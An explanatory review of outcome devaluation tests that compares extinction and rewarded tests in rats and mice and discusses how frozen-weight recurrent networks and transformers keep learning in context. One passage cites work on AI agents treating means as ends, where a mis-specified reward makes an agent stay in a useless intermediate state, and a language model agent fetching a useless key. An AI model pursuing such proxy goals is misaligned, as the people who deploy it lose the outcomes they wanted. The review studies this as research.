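# Extinction tests and rewarded tests of outcome devaluation in recurrent and in-context learning agents

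## Outcome devaluation and the reason for testing without the outcome

An outcome devaluation test shows whether an agent performs an action for the sake of its outcome. The experimenter lets the agent learn that an action earns some outcome, makes the outcome worthless, and then watches whether the agent continues the action. Psychologists at Cambridge developed the method with rats around 1980. Others have since used it with children, healthy adults and psychiatric patients, and a few researchers now propose it for machines.

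Most of these experiments end with an extinction test, in which the action is available but no longer produces any outcome. For example, a rat that has developed an aversion to sucrose can press its lever again, but pressing delivers no sucrose. Experimenters withhold the sucrose because delivering it could give the rat another reason to stop pressing.

### Training, devaluation, test

A hungry rat is placed in a small chamber with a lever that delivers sucrose pellets, usually after only some presses. The rat soon presses steadily. Its pressing would look the same whether it pressed to get sucrose or, with no thought of sucrose, pressed only because pressing in this chamber had been rewarded before.

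The experimenter now changes the value of sucrose to the rat, away from the lever. In one method, the rat eats some pellets, an injection of lithium chloride makes it sick, and afterwards it rejects the pellets. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual comparison, in which a second group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days. These rats have been just as sick but still like the food. Another method is feeding to satiety, in which the rat eats its fill of sucrose shortly before the test, while comparison rats fill up on something else. Experimenters have more options with people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) lists several, including disconnecting the electrodes that delivered a shock and telling participants that an outcome no longer counts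 for anything. A rat cannot be told this, and often has to taste the devalued food before its pressing changes, which psychologists call incentive learning.

Whatever the method, the rat has never obtained the food in its devalued state by pressing the lever. It has pressed the lever for sucrose and enjoyed it, and on separate occasions it has eaten sucrose and been sick.

The experimenter then returns the lever. In the version that *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) describes as typical, the animal has learned two actions that produce different foods, has eaten its fill of one food, and now chooses between the actions while neither produces food. Animals and people usually do less of the action that produced the food they no longer want. The test measures the devaluation effect, which is the difference in choice between agents whose outcome the experimenter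 devalued and matched agents whose outcome kept its value. With two actions, each animal can serve as its own comparison.

### What the rat might have learned

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the agent chooses it because it expects the action to produce a certain outcome and currently values that outcome. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the action earned reward there before, whatever its outcome is worth now. A rat that presses a lever out of habit might keep pressing even if it would refuse the pellet.

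A parallel distinction exists in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn from reward. A model-free learner stores how much reward each action has led to, but not which outcome the action produces. A model-based learner stores which outcome each action produces and uses that to work out the action's value when choosing. As Gershman, Markman and Otto explain in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, the model-free learner needs less computation to choose, since it only looks up a stored value, but it needs a lot of experience before its values are accurate. The model-based learner learns more from the same experience but needs more computation. Many theorists identify habits with model-free learning and goal-directed actions with model-based learning. This is a theory about animals, and not everyone accepts it.

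The two learners behave differently from their first chance to press in the test. Suppose that training has left pressing with a stored value of 1, and that the rat now values sucrose at −1. Neither learner has pressed since training. The model-free learner can update the value of pressing only by pressing, so it starts pressing as readily as a rat that still likes sucrose. The model-based learner has learned that pressing produces sucrose, so it applies the new value of −1 and holds back.

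Gershman and colleagues also describe a mixed design called DYNA. A DYNA agent chooses by stored values alone, but between choices it replays past actions, simulates their results with its model of the world, and updates the stored values. Its stored value for pressing could therefore drop without any new presses. In four experiments with people, Gershman and colleagues found that choices fitted this design better than either learner alone. A DYNA agent would press less after devaluation, but only if it knew what pressing leads to. The devaluation test therefore still detects that knowledge, though it does not show whether the agent used it when choosing or beforehand.

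### Why the experimenter withholds the pellet

If the experimenter left the pellets in place, psychologists would call this a rewarded test. The action still produces the devalued outcome, so the agent gets feedback on the outcome's current value. The first press would be as informative as before, but one press is little evidence, and experimenters normally count presses over a whole session.

In a rewarded test, a rat that presses out of habit gets a pellet it now finds disgusting, so its stored value for pressing has already fallen by the second press. After a few pellets, it presses less than a rat that still likes sucrose. The experimenter sees the same drop that foresight would have produced, even though the rat did not foresee the outcome.

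A toy calculation shows the problem. A purely model-free learner starts the test with a value of 1 for pressing, and each press moves that value a fifth of the way towards the reward it earned: new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value). The reward for a sucrose pellet is −1 in the devalued group and 1 in the comparison group. A press that earns no pellet has a reward of 0 in both groups.

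| Presses made in the test | Rewarded test, devalued | Rewarded test, comparison | Extinction test, devalued | Extinction test, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.18 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

When presses produce pellets during the test, the two groups begin to respond differently within a few presses, even though no animal in either group knows what the lever produces. In extinction, presses produce no pellets, so the stored values fall equally in both groups. A model-free learner therefore shows no devaluation effect however long the test runs, and any difference between the groups must come from something the animals learned before the test.

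De Wit and colleagues give the standard rationale, that extinction prevents further learning during the test. The rats do still learn that the lever no longer delivers food, but they can't learn about the devalued food by pressing it, so both groups have the same thing to learn. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) explain in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* that a preference in extinction must therefore depend on what the subject learned during training about which response earns which outcome, combined with a judgement of how desirable those outcomes are now.

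### The founding experiments and the effect of overtraining

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated strictly within each session in another. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food earned by pressing, and the control group to the second food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less in extinction than the control group.

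The free food controlled for general effects of the aversion treatment. Rats in both groups had learned to dislike a food they knew from training, so a general loss of appetite or lingering distress from the treatment should have slowed both groups. The groups differed only in whether the devalued food was the one the lever had produced. Adams and Dickinson also ran reacquisition tests, with the foods back as rewards, and these confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the control rats' continued pressing was not due to a failure to learn the aversion.

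Adams followed this up in 1982 by varying the amount of training. Klossek and colleagues report that some rats made 100 reinforced presses before devaluation and others made 500. In extinction, devaluing the food reduced pressing in the 100-press rats but not in the 500-press rats. Overtraining seemed to have turned an action into a habit. Gershman and colleagues write that the moderately trained rats stopped pressing, which is a stronger claim than the reduction Klossek and colleagues report, but a reduction is enough to support the argument.

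That finding became the textbook account of how habits form, but the evidence for it is mixed. Klossek and colleagues cite experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats could choose between two or more responses, each earning a different food, and stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extensive training. Their own study found something similar in 42 three- and four-year-olds who touched pictures on a screen to start cartoon clips. Children who could choose between two pictures during training later favoured the one whose cartoon they had not grown tired of. Children who had seen the pictures one at a time showed no such preference after only about ten clips of each cartoon, so insensitivity evidently does not require long training.

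Long training does not guarantee a habit. Bouton reports that rats that pressed only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings of press and pellet. Simpler procedures can produce a habit in about 360 pairings. Half of the tones had brought no pellet, and the habit did appear when every tone brought at least one. Bouton proposes that an animal stops attending to what it does once the reward becomes fully predictable. The evidence that overtraining produces habits is even weaker in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the effect, using shocks and loud noises as well as rewards, and failed each time.

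Researchers also disagree about what persistent pressing means. It may reflect a strong habit or, as de Wit and colleagues point out, only weak goal-directed control. Dezfouli and colleagues explain it without a model-free learner. They propose that practice joins single actions into sequences that the agent plans with as whole units, so its plans don't reflect a change in the value of something inside the sequence. Persistent pressing is therefore less informative than reduced pressing in extinction, which very probably means that the agent had learned what outcome its action produced.

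### From rats to artificial agents

The weights of a neural network are the numbers set by its training, and researchers normally leave them unchanged when they test it. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, which is activity carried from one step to the next that can store information about recent events. A language model has a context, which is the text it is currently reading, including the record of its own actions and their results. An episode is a run of steps after which the hidden state or context is cleared. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) note in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology* that starting a fresh conversation with a language model removes what its context carried but not what its weights carry. An agent with frozen weights can therefore still learn during a test, because its hidden state or context can change.

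Researchers want to learn from such a test whether an agent still pursues something it first pursued as a means once that thing no longer serves its end. For example, an agent that earns reward by opening doors will learn to fetch keys. If the doors are removed, it may stop collecting keys or continue.

The second possibility can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an example with three states: a common state that gives no reward and takes a long time to leave, an intermediate state that gives a reward of −1 per step, and a goal state that gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state. The intermediate state is worth entering only because it leads to the goal. Suppose the agent's reward function wrongly assigns M/20 to the intermediate state. If leaving the common state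 takes a hundred steps on average, pursuing the goal earns roughly M/100 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20. The agent therefore stays there permanently and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst result any policy can achieve. The mistake in this example is in the reward function that people supplied, whereas a devaluation test would check for a similar mistake in what an agent has learned to pursue.

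There is little direct evidence on that. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate small text-based grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. With no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards it. This resembles pursuing a means after it has stopped serving its end, but the model had not first learned in these mazes that keys were useful and then seen them become useless. A prompt told it what the symbols meant, and the key, a conspicuous object, could have distracted it for other reasons.

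Schulz and Scheuber have outlined, but not run, an experiment much closer to Adams's as a way of studying compulsive behaviour. Two identical copies of an agent earn rewards for their responses, one briefly and the other at length. The experimenter then sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, or tells the copies that the outcome is worthless, and tests both without feedback so that they cannot learn from the test.

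## What extinction tests and rewarded tests show in animals

Many researchers run both tests on the same animals, usually first in extinction and then with the food restored. The results often differ because pressing less in extinction depends on what the animal learned in training, whereas pressing less in a rewarded test may result from the food delivered during the test.

### Habits that appear only in extinction

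Nelson and Killcross (2013), in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, gave 32 rats amphetamine daily for a week. In their earlier work, this treatment had made rats form habits unusually quickly. After a week without injections, the rats learned to press a lever for a sweet drink. Before training sessions, half of them received α-flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, and the other half received saline. Each rat earned 120 drinks on the main training schedule, so both groups had the same experience of the outcome. Half the rats in each group then received lithium chloride after drinking, which gave them an aversion to the drink. All the rats then had a 10-minute extinction test and, a day later, a 15-minute test in which pressing earned the drink again.

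In extinction, the rats trained on α-flupenthixol pressed less if they had acquired the aversion, while those trained on saline pressed about as much either way. This difference in the devaluation effect between the drug groups was significant (F(1,28) = 4.30, p < 0.05). F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and is around 1 when there is no real effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.

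The difference between the drug groups was gone the next day, when the drink was available again. Devaluation reduced pressing (F(1,28) = 10.04, p < 0.01), with no sign that the reduction depended on the drug (F < 1). With only a rewarded test, Nelson and Killcross would have concluded that devaluation affected both groups equally and missed the habit in the rats trained on saline.

During the extinction test, rats with the aversion visited the cup where the drink normally arrived at 39% of their usual rate, compared with 109% for rats without it, and this difference did not depend on the drug either. The saline-trained rats with the aversion were therefore already avoiding the cup while still pressing the lever, so they had not simply started to dislike the drink between the two tests.

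The result in extinction was only just significant, but a second experiment with a more selective dopamine blocker showed the same pattern more clearly. Every rat in both experiments had received amphetamine, so the evidence that amphetamine caused the habit comes from a separate experiment, in which Nelson and Killcross gave 64 rats the same training without the drug. Devaluation reduced those rats' pressing in extinction. Amphetamine doesn't always have this effect. *Neither amphetamine nor sub-anesthetic ketamine treatment during adolescence impairs devaluation* reports normal sensitivity to devaluation in adult rats that had received amphetamine during adolescence.

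Rats can show the same pattern without any drug. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals, each signal a combination of light and sound. One lever delivered sucrose pellets during one signal, and the other lever delivered the same pellets during the other signal. Half the rats then acquired an aversion to the pellets. In extinction, the rats still chose the correct lever for each signal, so they remembered the task well, but the aversion made no detectable difference to how much they pressed. When pressing earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed much less than the others (F(1,18) = 19.31, p < 0.001).

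Turner and Balleine also examined when the difference appeared in the rewarded session. In the first interval, before any pellet had arrived, the two groups pressed at about the same rate (p = 0.79). They differed in every later block. We would expect this timing if the pellets themselves caused the drop, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The first interval came before the first signal, when pressing had never earned a pellet, and rats generally pressed little at such times. Once a signal began, a press could earn a pellet every 15 seconds, so even a one-minute average could include presses made after several pellets.

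The second experiment produced a goal-directed action and a habit in the same rats. For the last three training sessions, one signal led to reward on only half of its presentations, while the other still led to reward every time. In extinction, devaluation reduced pressing of the correct lever during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. This agrees with Bouton's proposal that habits form when reward becomes fully predictable. In the rewarded test, devaluation reduced pressing during both signals, and the effect was statistically stronger for the reliable signal (F(1,21) = 23.34, against 11.77), where extinction had shown none. The rewarded test alone could not have shown which action was the habit.

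Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, report a similar contrast in 24 rats trained with two levers that earned different foods. While available, each lever delivered food about every 15 seconds for half the rats and about every 90 seconds for the other half. Only the rats on the 90-second schedule pressed less for the devalued food in extinction, but both groups did so when the levers delivered food again. But the difference between the groups' devaluation effects in extinction was not significant (p = 0.09), so this is weaker evidence that the frequently rewarded rats had formed a habit.

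### An ambiguous result after cocaine

LeBlanc, Maidment and Ostlund (2013), in *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, ran an extinction test and a rewarded test back to back in one session. Their rats received six daily injections of cocaine or saline and, about two weeks later, learned to press a lever for a new kind of pellet. Before a test, each rat spent an hour eating as much as it liked of either that pellet or a different one it had never worked for. Pressing then earned nothing for 5 minutes (extinction) and earned the training pellet for the next 25. Each rat did this twice, once after eating each kind of pellet, and LeBlanc and colleagues analysed 11 rats per group.

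| Part of the test | Devaluation effect in saline rats | Devaluation effect in cocaine rats | Difference between the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 5 minutes | t(10) = −3.84, p = 0.003 | t(10) = 0.20, not significant | F(1,18) = 4.34, p = 0.05 |
| Rewarded, first 10 minutes | F(1,10) = 6.53, p < 0.05 | F(1,10) = 0.54, not significant | F(1,20) = 0.96, not significant |

The t statistic in the first row also measures the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty. In extinction, the saline rats pressed less after filling up on the pellet they had worked for, but the cocaine rats did not. The difference between the groups was borderline, but it fits the idea that cocaine had made the rats more prone to habit.

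In the rewarded phase, devaluation reduced pressing across all 22 rats (F(1,20) = 4.60, p < 0.05), and the groups did not differ reliably. This is consistent with the cocaine rats having a habit but learning from the pellets, like the saline-trained rats in Nelson and Killcross's first experiment. But the cocaine group on its own showed no significant effect, which is consistent with the rats pressing regardless of what they were getting. With 11 rats in each group, the data are not enough to tell which happened. The groups could differ even though the test found no reliable difference, and a significant effect in only one group would not establish that they do.

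LeBlanc and colleagues suggest that the cocaine rats had some difficulty holding back from pressing, but say they cannot draw strong conclusions. Three years later, in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016) described the same rats as insensitive to devaluation even when pressing was rewarded, and called the finding remarkable. Although Ostlund co-wrote both papers, the original statistics don't support a conclusion that strong.

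LeBlanc and colleagues analysed only the first 10 of the 25 rewarded minutes, after seeing that the effect was clearest then for most rats. Choosing the period after looking at the data makes the p-values less trustworthy. They attribute the later fading of the effect to rats in the undevalued condition filling up on the pellets they earned. The toy calculation in the previous section kept the value of a pellet at 1 for the comparison group throughout, which is reasonable for a rat without an aversion over a few presses, but less so for a hungry rat that eats for 25 minutes. A rewarded test can therefore hide a real devaluation effect as well as create one, because the comparison animals may lose their appetite too.

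Halbout and colleagues gave 30 rats repeated injections of cocaine or saline and then trained them with two levers that earned different pellets. The test began with 5 minutes of extinction, followed by 15 minutes in which the levers delivered pellets. Both groups preferred the lever for the food they still wanted throughout the test, so the rewarded phase added only that this preference persisted when the rats received feedback.

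### What a rewarded test is good for

An animal that keeps pressing in extinction may have a habit, or it may still like the food. A rewarded test can help distinguish these possibilities, and most of the experimenters above used it for this. In Nelson and Killcross's first experiment, for example, the rats that had kept pressing in extinction pressed less when the drink returned, which showed that they did have an aversion to it.

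A rewarded test can also show that devaluation failed. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, Mangieri, Cofresí and Gonzales (2012) gave rats long training to press a lever for a sucrose solution, with or without alcohol. They then let the rats drink the solution in their home cages and injected them with lithium chloride, either soon afterwards or, as a comparison, a day later. In extinction, the rats trained on sucrose alone pressed equally in both conditions, as if long training had made pressing a habit. But when pressing earned sucrose again the next day, the rats injected soon after drinking pressed for it and drank it as much as the comparison rats did.

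Mangieri and colleagues concluded that the injection had probably failed to devalue the sucrose. Most rats had finished drinking within about 10 minutes but were injected 20 minutes after the bottle appeared, perhaps too late to connect the taste with the sickness. In a second experiment, they injected the sucrose rats within 10 minutes, and devaluation then reduced pressing in both tests. This shows that their procedure could work, and that the absence of an effect in the first experiment was poor evidence of a habit. Because they had also shortened the training, it doesn't show what the first group would have done after an effective devaluation.

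The second experiment also included rats that worked for sucrose with alcohol, which became available at unpredictable times. These rats pressed as much as their comparison group in extinction (p = 0.53) but far less once pressing was rewarded (p < 0.001). They had therefore acquired the aversion, so a failed devaluation could not explain why they kept pressing in extinction.

Researchers can also check how much an animal values a food without using the lever. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, mice went straight from a 15-minute extinction test to a cage where they could eat both the devalued food and another one. A consumption test like this measures what the animal wants to eat, whereas a rewarded test also depends on whether it can adjust its pressing. If pressing stays high when the food returns, the experimenter needs the consumption test to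 tell whether the animal still wants the food or has failed to adjust.

Nelson and Killcross needed the rewarded test for a third group of 32 amphetamine-treated rats, half of which had trained on eticlopride, a drug that blocks a different type of dopamine receptor. In extinction, devaluation did not reduce pressing in either the eticlopride rats or those trained on saline. When pressing earned the drink again, the saline rats with the aversion cut their pressing sharply, but the eticlopride rats with the aversion pressed as much as those without it. The devaluation effect differed reliably between the eticlopride and saline rats (F(1,28) = 5.47, p < 0.05), whereas LeBlanc and colleagues had found no such difference after cocaine.

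Nelson and Killcross confirmed that the eticlopride rats had acquired the aversion by offering every rat the drink freely for 15 minutes. Eticlopride rats with the aversion drank 4.2 ml on average, compared with 7.0 ml for those without it. The saline rats drank 3.3 and 6.2 ml, respectively. The eticlopride rats with the aversion wanted the drink less, and in the rewarded test they also visited the cup less, but they kept pressing the lever that delivered it.

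Nelson and Killcross call this behaviour compulsive, and measuring it is the other legitimate use of a rewarded test. The test has to deliver the bad outcome because the experimenter wants to know whether the animal will persist despite it. Most habits do not persist under such feedback. The simple model-free learner in the toy calculation would have slowed down within a few presses, so a stored value that devaluation left unchanged is not enough to explain why the eticlopride rats kept pressing.

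When an animal has two levers, the experimenter must also keep the devalued food in a rewarded test from reducing the animal's work for the other food. Hu and colleagues tested the levers on separate days because both foods arrived in the same cup, and a food the rat now disliked might have discouraged it from working for the other.

### The cost of testing in extinction

Withholding food makes animals press less, however much they value it. In LeBlanc and colleagues' experiment, rats pressed less in the extinction phase of their second test than in that of their first (F(1,18) = 13.02, p < 0.01), even though they had a day of rewarded training in between. LeBlanc and colleagues attribute the decline to the first period of extinction. The decline could have passed for a devaluation effect if they had always tested the devalued pellet second, or masked one if they had always tested it first.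 They balanced the order across rats and included it in their analysis.

In a single long test, pressing also approaches zero in both groups, which leaves less room for a difference between them. Many experimenters therefore keep the test short. LeBlanc and colleagues, Halbout and colleagues, and *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* used 5 minutes, and *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* used only 3. But rats and mice make few presses in a few minutes, so noise can hide a small difference.

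How quickly pressing declines depends on the training. Turner and Balleine presented eight two-minute signals in their first extinction test. The rats pressed most during the first signal and then at a lower but steady rate across the other seven, although they slowed within each signal. Turner and Balleine suggest that this persistence fits a habit, but note that they would need to compare it with a goal-directed action trained in the same way.

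Experimenters mainly guard against other explanations by comparing the devalued outcome with one they have not devalued. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had one extinction test after filling up on the flavour it had worked for and another after filling up on a different flavour, with the order balanced across mice. The reward was missing in both tests and the mice ate a similar amount before each, so neither the missing reward nor the amount eaten could by itself explain a difference in pressing.

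Comparing an animal only with its own earlier behaviour is riskier. Mangieri and colleagues ran extinction sessions before devaluation to get a baseline for each rat, and in their early experiments about a third of the rats changed their pressing by more than 40% from one session to the next. Without a comparison group, a drop of that size after devaluation would be weak evidence of a devaluation effect. The two groups must also start out similar, because rats that expect different amounts of food may respond differently when it stops. Turner and Balleine therefore matched their groups before devaluation on how fast they pressed, how many pellets they earned, how often they chose the correct lever and how often they checked the cup.

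## How recurrent agents relearn during a test with frozen weights

Experimenters cannot stop a rat from learning during a test, so they withhold the food. They can stop a neural network without memory from learning by freezing its weights, which lets them leave the outcomes in place and count choices for as long as necessary. A recurrent network or a transformer with frozen weights can still learn from the outcomes it observes, and in some experiments a single outcome was enough.

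### What freezing the weights fixes

A memoryless network computes its action from the current observation alone. Its policy, π(a | x), is the probability of taking action a given observation x, and is determined by the network's weights. If the weights are frozen, the same observation produces the same action probabilities throughout a test, regardless of the rewards the agent earns.

A recurrent network also uses its hidden state, which it recomputes at every step from the previous hidden state and the latest input. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, therefore describe its policy as history-dependent. The action at step t depends on

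Hₜ = (x₀, a₀, r₀, x₁, a₁, r₁, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ),

which contains every observation x, action a and reward r since the episode began. Freezing the weights fixes how the network turns a history into an action. The history itself grows with every step, so the network can act differently when it meets the same situation again. A reinforcement learning algorithm is also just a mapping from histories to action probabilities, as *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) points out. A frozen network can therefore be a complete learning algorithm, much as a spreadsheet can keep a running average without anyone editing the formula.

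One recurrent unit is enough to show this. Suppose its activity m tracks how well an action pays, and each time the agent tries the action, the network computes

new m = 0.5 × old m + 0.5 × reward.

The two 0.5s are weights, and m is part of the hidden state. If the action used to earn 1 and now earns 0, m falls from 1 to 0.5 after one try and to 0.25 after two, with no change in the weights. This is the same model-free rule as in the toy calculation for rats, except that the value moves halfway towards each new reward instead of a fifth of the way.

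A transformer, the design behind most language models, gets the same result by rereading the record of earlier steps in its context each time it acts. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define in-context reinforcement learning as learning in which the parameters stay fixed at test time and the agent improves its later choices only through evidence in its context.

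Whether an agent is memoryless depends on its inputs as well as its design. A network with no hidden state can still switch away from an action that has just failed if its current observation includes its last action and last reward.

### How a network acquires a learning procedure

Having a hidden state makes this kind of learning possible, but the weights must also make the hidden state store something useful. A meta-learner gets such weights from training on many related tasks. Wang and colleagues began with two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options that pay off with unknown probabilities. Their procedure was as follows:

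1. Draw a new bandit at random, with each arm's chance of paying 1 anywhere between 0 and 1, and clear the hidden state.
2. On each trial, give the network its last action, its last reward and the trial number. The network outputs a probability for each arm and an estimate of the reward to come, and it then plays an arm.
3. Keep the same bandit for 100 trials, carrying the hidden state from each trial to the next.
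4. Adjust the weights with a conventional model-free algorithm so that the network earns more over a whole episode.
5. Repeat with new bandits for 20,000 episodes.
6. Set the learning rate of the weights to zero and test the network on 300 new bandits.

Either arm can be the better one, so a fixed preference earns no more than chance over many episodes. Training can increase total reward only by producing weights that make each choice depend on the results so far. These slow weight changes produce a network whose hidden state changes quickly.

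The idea that a network can learn without changing its weights predates the work of Wang and colleagues. They cite a 1990 paper by Cotter and Conwell, *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, and work from 2001 in which Hochreiter and colleagues gave a recurrent network the correct answer to the previous problem at each step. Wang and colleagues gave their network the previous reward instead, so it had to learn from reward.

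Duan and colleagues developed a very similar method, RL², at about the same time. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain that its hidden state persists across episodes of the same task and resets only when a new task begins. *METTA* (2026) describes a more recent meta-learner with one memory for the current episode and another that collects information across episodes. Returning such an agent to its starting position does not erase what it has learned, so an experimenter who wants a fresh start has to clear its memory too.

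The method does not always produce a good learner. Hoppmann and Scholz report that on several benchmarks of simulated movement, RL² improved slightly at first and then hardly at all. An experimenter therefore can't assume either that a recurrent agent will relearn during a test or that it won't.

### Learning with the learning rate at zero

On the new bandits, Wang and colleagues' network still learned which arm gave more reward. It lost less reward through poor choices than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the optimal strategy. These results are averages over the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so a typical network may do worse. Wang and colleagues selected those 5 using half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half.

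When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs and left the other inputs in place, performance fell to chance because nothing in the history indicated which arm was better. The improvement within an episode must therefore have come from the rewards the network observed. Those include rewards of 0, so an unrewarded trial also gives the network information.

A single reward from one arm can make such a network switch to another arm it has not yet tried in that episode. In another experiment, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, but the size of its reward identified the valuable arm (0.2 meant arm 2, for example). The trained network played the eleventh arm first and the valuable arm from then on. In a devaluation test, a network like this might not need to sample the alternative before abandoning the devalued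 action.

The speed of learning can also change with circumstances. Wang and colleagues trained a network on two-armed bandits whose payoff probabilities shifted slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, with only the rewards to indicate which kind of episode it was in. They then fitted the same model-free rule to its choices, leaving the size of each step open:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value, r is the reward and α is the learning rate, which was 0.2 in the toy calculation and 0.5 in the one-unit example. The fitted α was higher when the payoffs shifted quickly. When Wang and colleagues fitted the same rule to a simulated learner with a constant α, they recovered that constant, so the fitting method had not created the difference. The fit to the network improved further when they allowed for some choices that the stored values did not explain, which suggests that the network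 was not following exactly this rule.

The best constant learning rate α for these bandits was 0.5, while the algorithm that trained the weights used a learning rate of 0.001. The two rates are not in the same units, since α scales changes to a value and the other scales changes to the weights. Still, a network that took thousands of episodes to train can evidently change its choices within a few trials.

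The clearest case of fast learning is an experiment by Wang and colleagues, modelled on Harry Harlow's 1949 work with monkeys. Harlow let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, the same one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after a set number of trials. With enough practice, the monkeys chose correctly from the second trial with each new pair. Wang and colleagues used pairs of photographs on a simulated screen, which swapped sides at random. One photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. They froze the network's weights and tested it on photographs it had never seen in training. Its first choice was a guess, but from the second trial it always chose the rewarded photograph, whichever one it had tried first. Not every network learned to do this, and only 43% of training runs reached the highest level of performance with the better of two designs,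 compared with 26% for the other.

Wang and colleagues also discuss a navigation experiment by Mirowski and colleagues in which the goal moved to a new place in each episode. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to find it the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a memoryless network got no faster. But the memoryless network received only the current image, without its last action and reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

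### Evidence from transformers and mice

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, varied the size of an agent's memory. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each arm of a three-armed bandit from a record of recent actions and rewards. On their scale, random choice scores 0 and an agent that already knows the best arm scores 1. With room for only 32 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), the agent did not learn and scored −0.05, no better than chance. Its score was 0.55 with 64 tokens, peaked at 0.79 with 256, and was 0.70 with 1,024.

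A long memory was not enough either. When each bandit lasted 30 rounds on average, the agent with 1,024 tokens scored 0.70, but when a new bandit arrived after every round, it scored 0.04. Past rewards are useless if the payoffs have already changed, so training does not teach the agent to use them.

A transformer with frozen weights can carry out a standard model-free algorithm. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved this for SARSA and one simplified transformer layer. The layer receives its current value estimates and some recent experience, and outputs updated estimates, which go into its next input. The learning rate α is stored in the layer's weights, so freezing them fixes how much the agent learns from each reward, but the value estimates can still change.

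SARSA normally accounts for later rewards as well as the immediate one. When a choice has no later consequences and each action has a separate value, Liang and Lai's update after one try is Q ← Q + α(r − Q). They also trained such layers to imitate SARSA, and the layers followed it closely on new problems. Because the layers were trained by imitation, this result does not show that a transformer trained to earn reward would learn the same rule. Wang and colleagues' network, for instance, behaved on one task in a way that researchers usually interpret as model-based.

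Whether a recurrent network can learn with frozen weights can depend on how it was trained. Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to predict reward from two cues, updating the weights at every step. For some networks, the same cue always came before reward, while for others the cues repeatedly swapped roles. Lee and colleagues then froze the weights by setting their learning rate to zero. Only the networks trained on reversals could still update their predictions.

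Mice showed a similar difference. They learned which of two odours came before a drop of water, and licked in anticipation of it. When an odour stopped predicting water, the time constant of the change in licking, a measure of how long it took, was 52.3 trials in mice with no experience of reversals and 8.1 in mice with plenty. When an odour began to predict water, the figures were 80.5 and 2.4. Lee and colleagues also infused the amygdala with a drug that blocks changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. The drug impaired initial learning but had no effect on mice that were used to reversals. Those mice also forgot by the next day which odour currently predicted water, whereas mice trained on the stable task still remembered after eight days.

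Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, had earlier found a comparable division in another part of the mouse brain. Their mice chose between two spouts, one of which delivered water more often, and the better spout changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice learned to follow recent rewards, but they took longer if the researchers blocked a common form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex after every choice. The same treatment made no detectable difference to mice that had already mastered the task. But when the researchers silenced the region's activity before a choice, past rewards largely stopped influencing that choice.

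The study compared the mice with recurrent networks whose weights stayed fixed throughout each session of 500 trials. Silencing 30% of a network's units before a choice also weakened the influence of past rewards. The parallel is suggestive, but synaptic change is harder to prevent in a brain than in a network. The treatment blocked one kind of synaptic change in one region, so other kinds could still have contributed. The evidence that expert mice did not need the blocked kind is a lack of effect in five animals.

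The rats in most devaluation experiments are more like the mice on the stable task, because each lever earned the same food throughout training. A meta-learner may have practised on thousands of tasks in which the better action kept changing, so a rewarded test will probably mislead an experimenter more about a meta-learner than about a rat.

### A rewarded test with three agents

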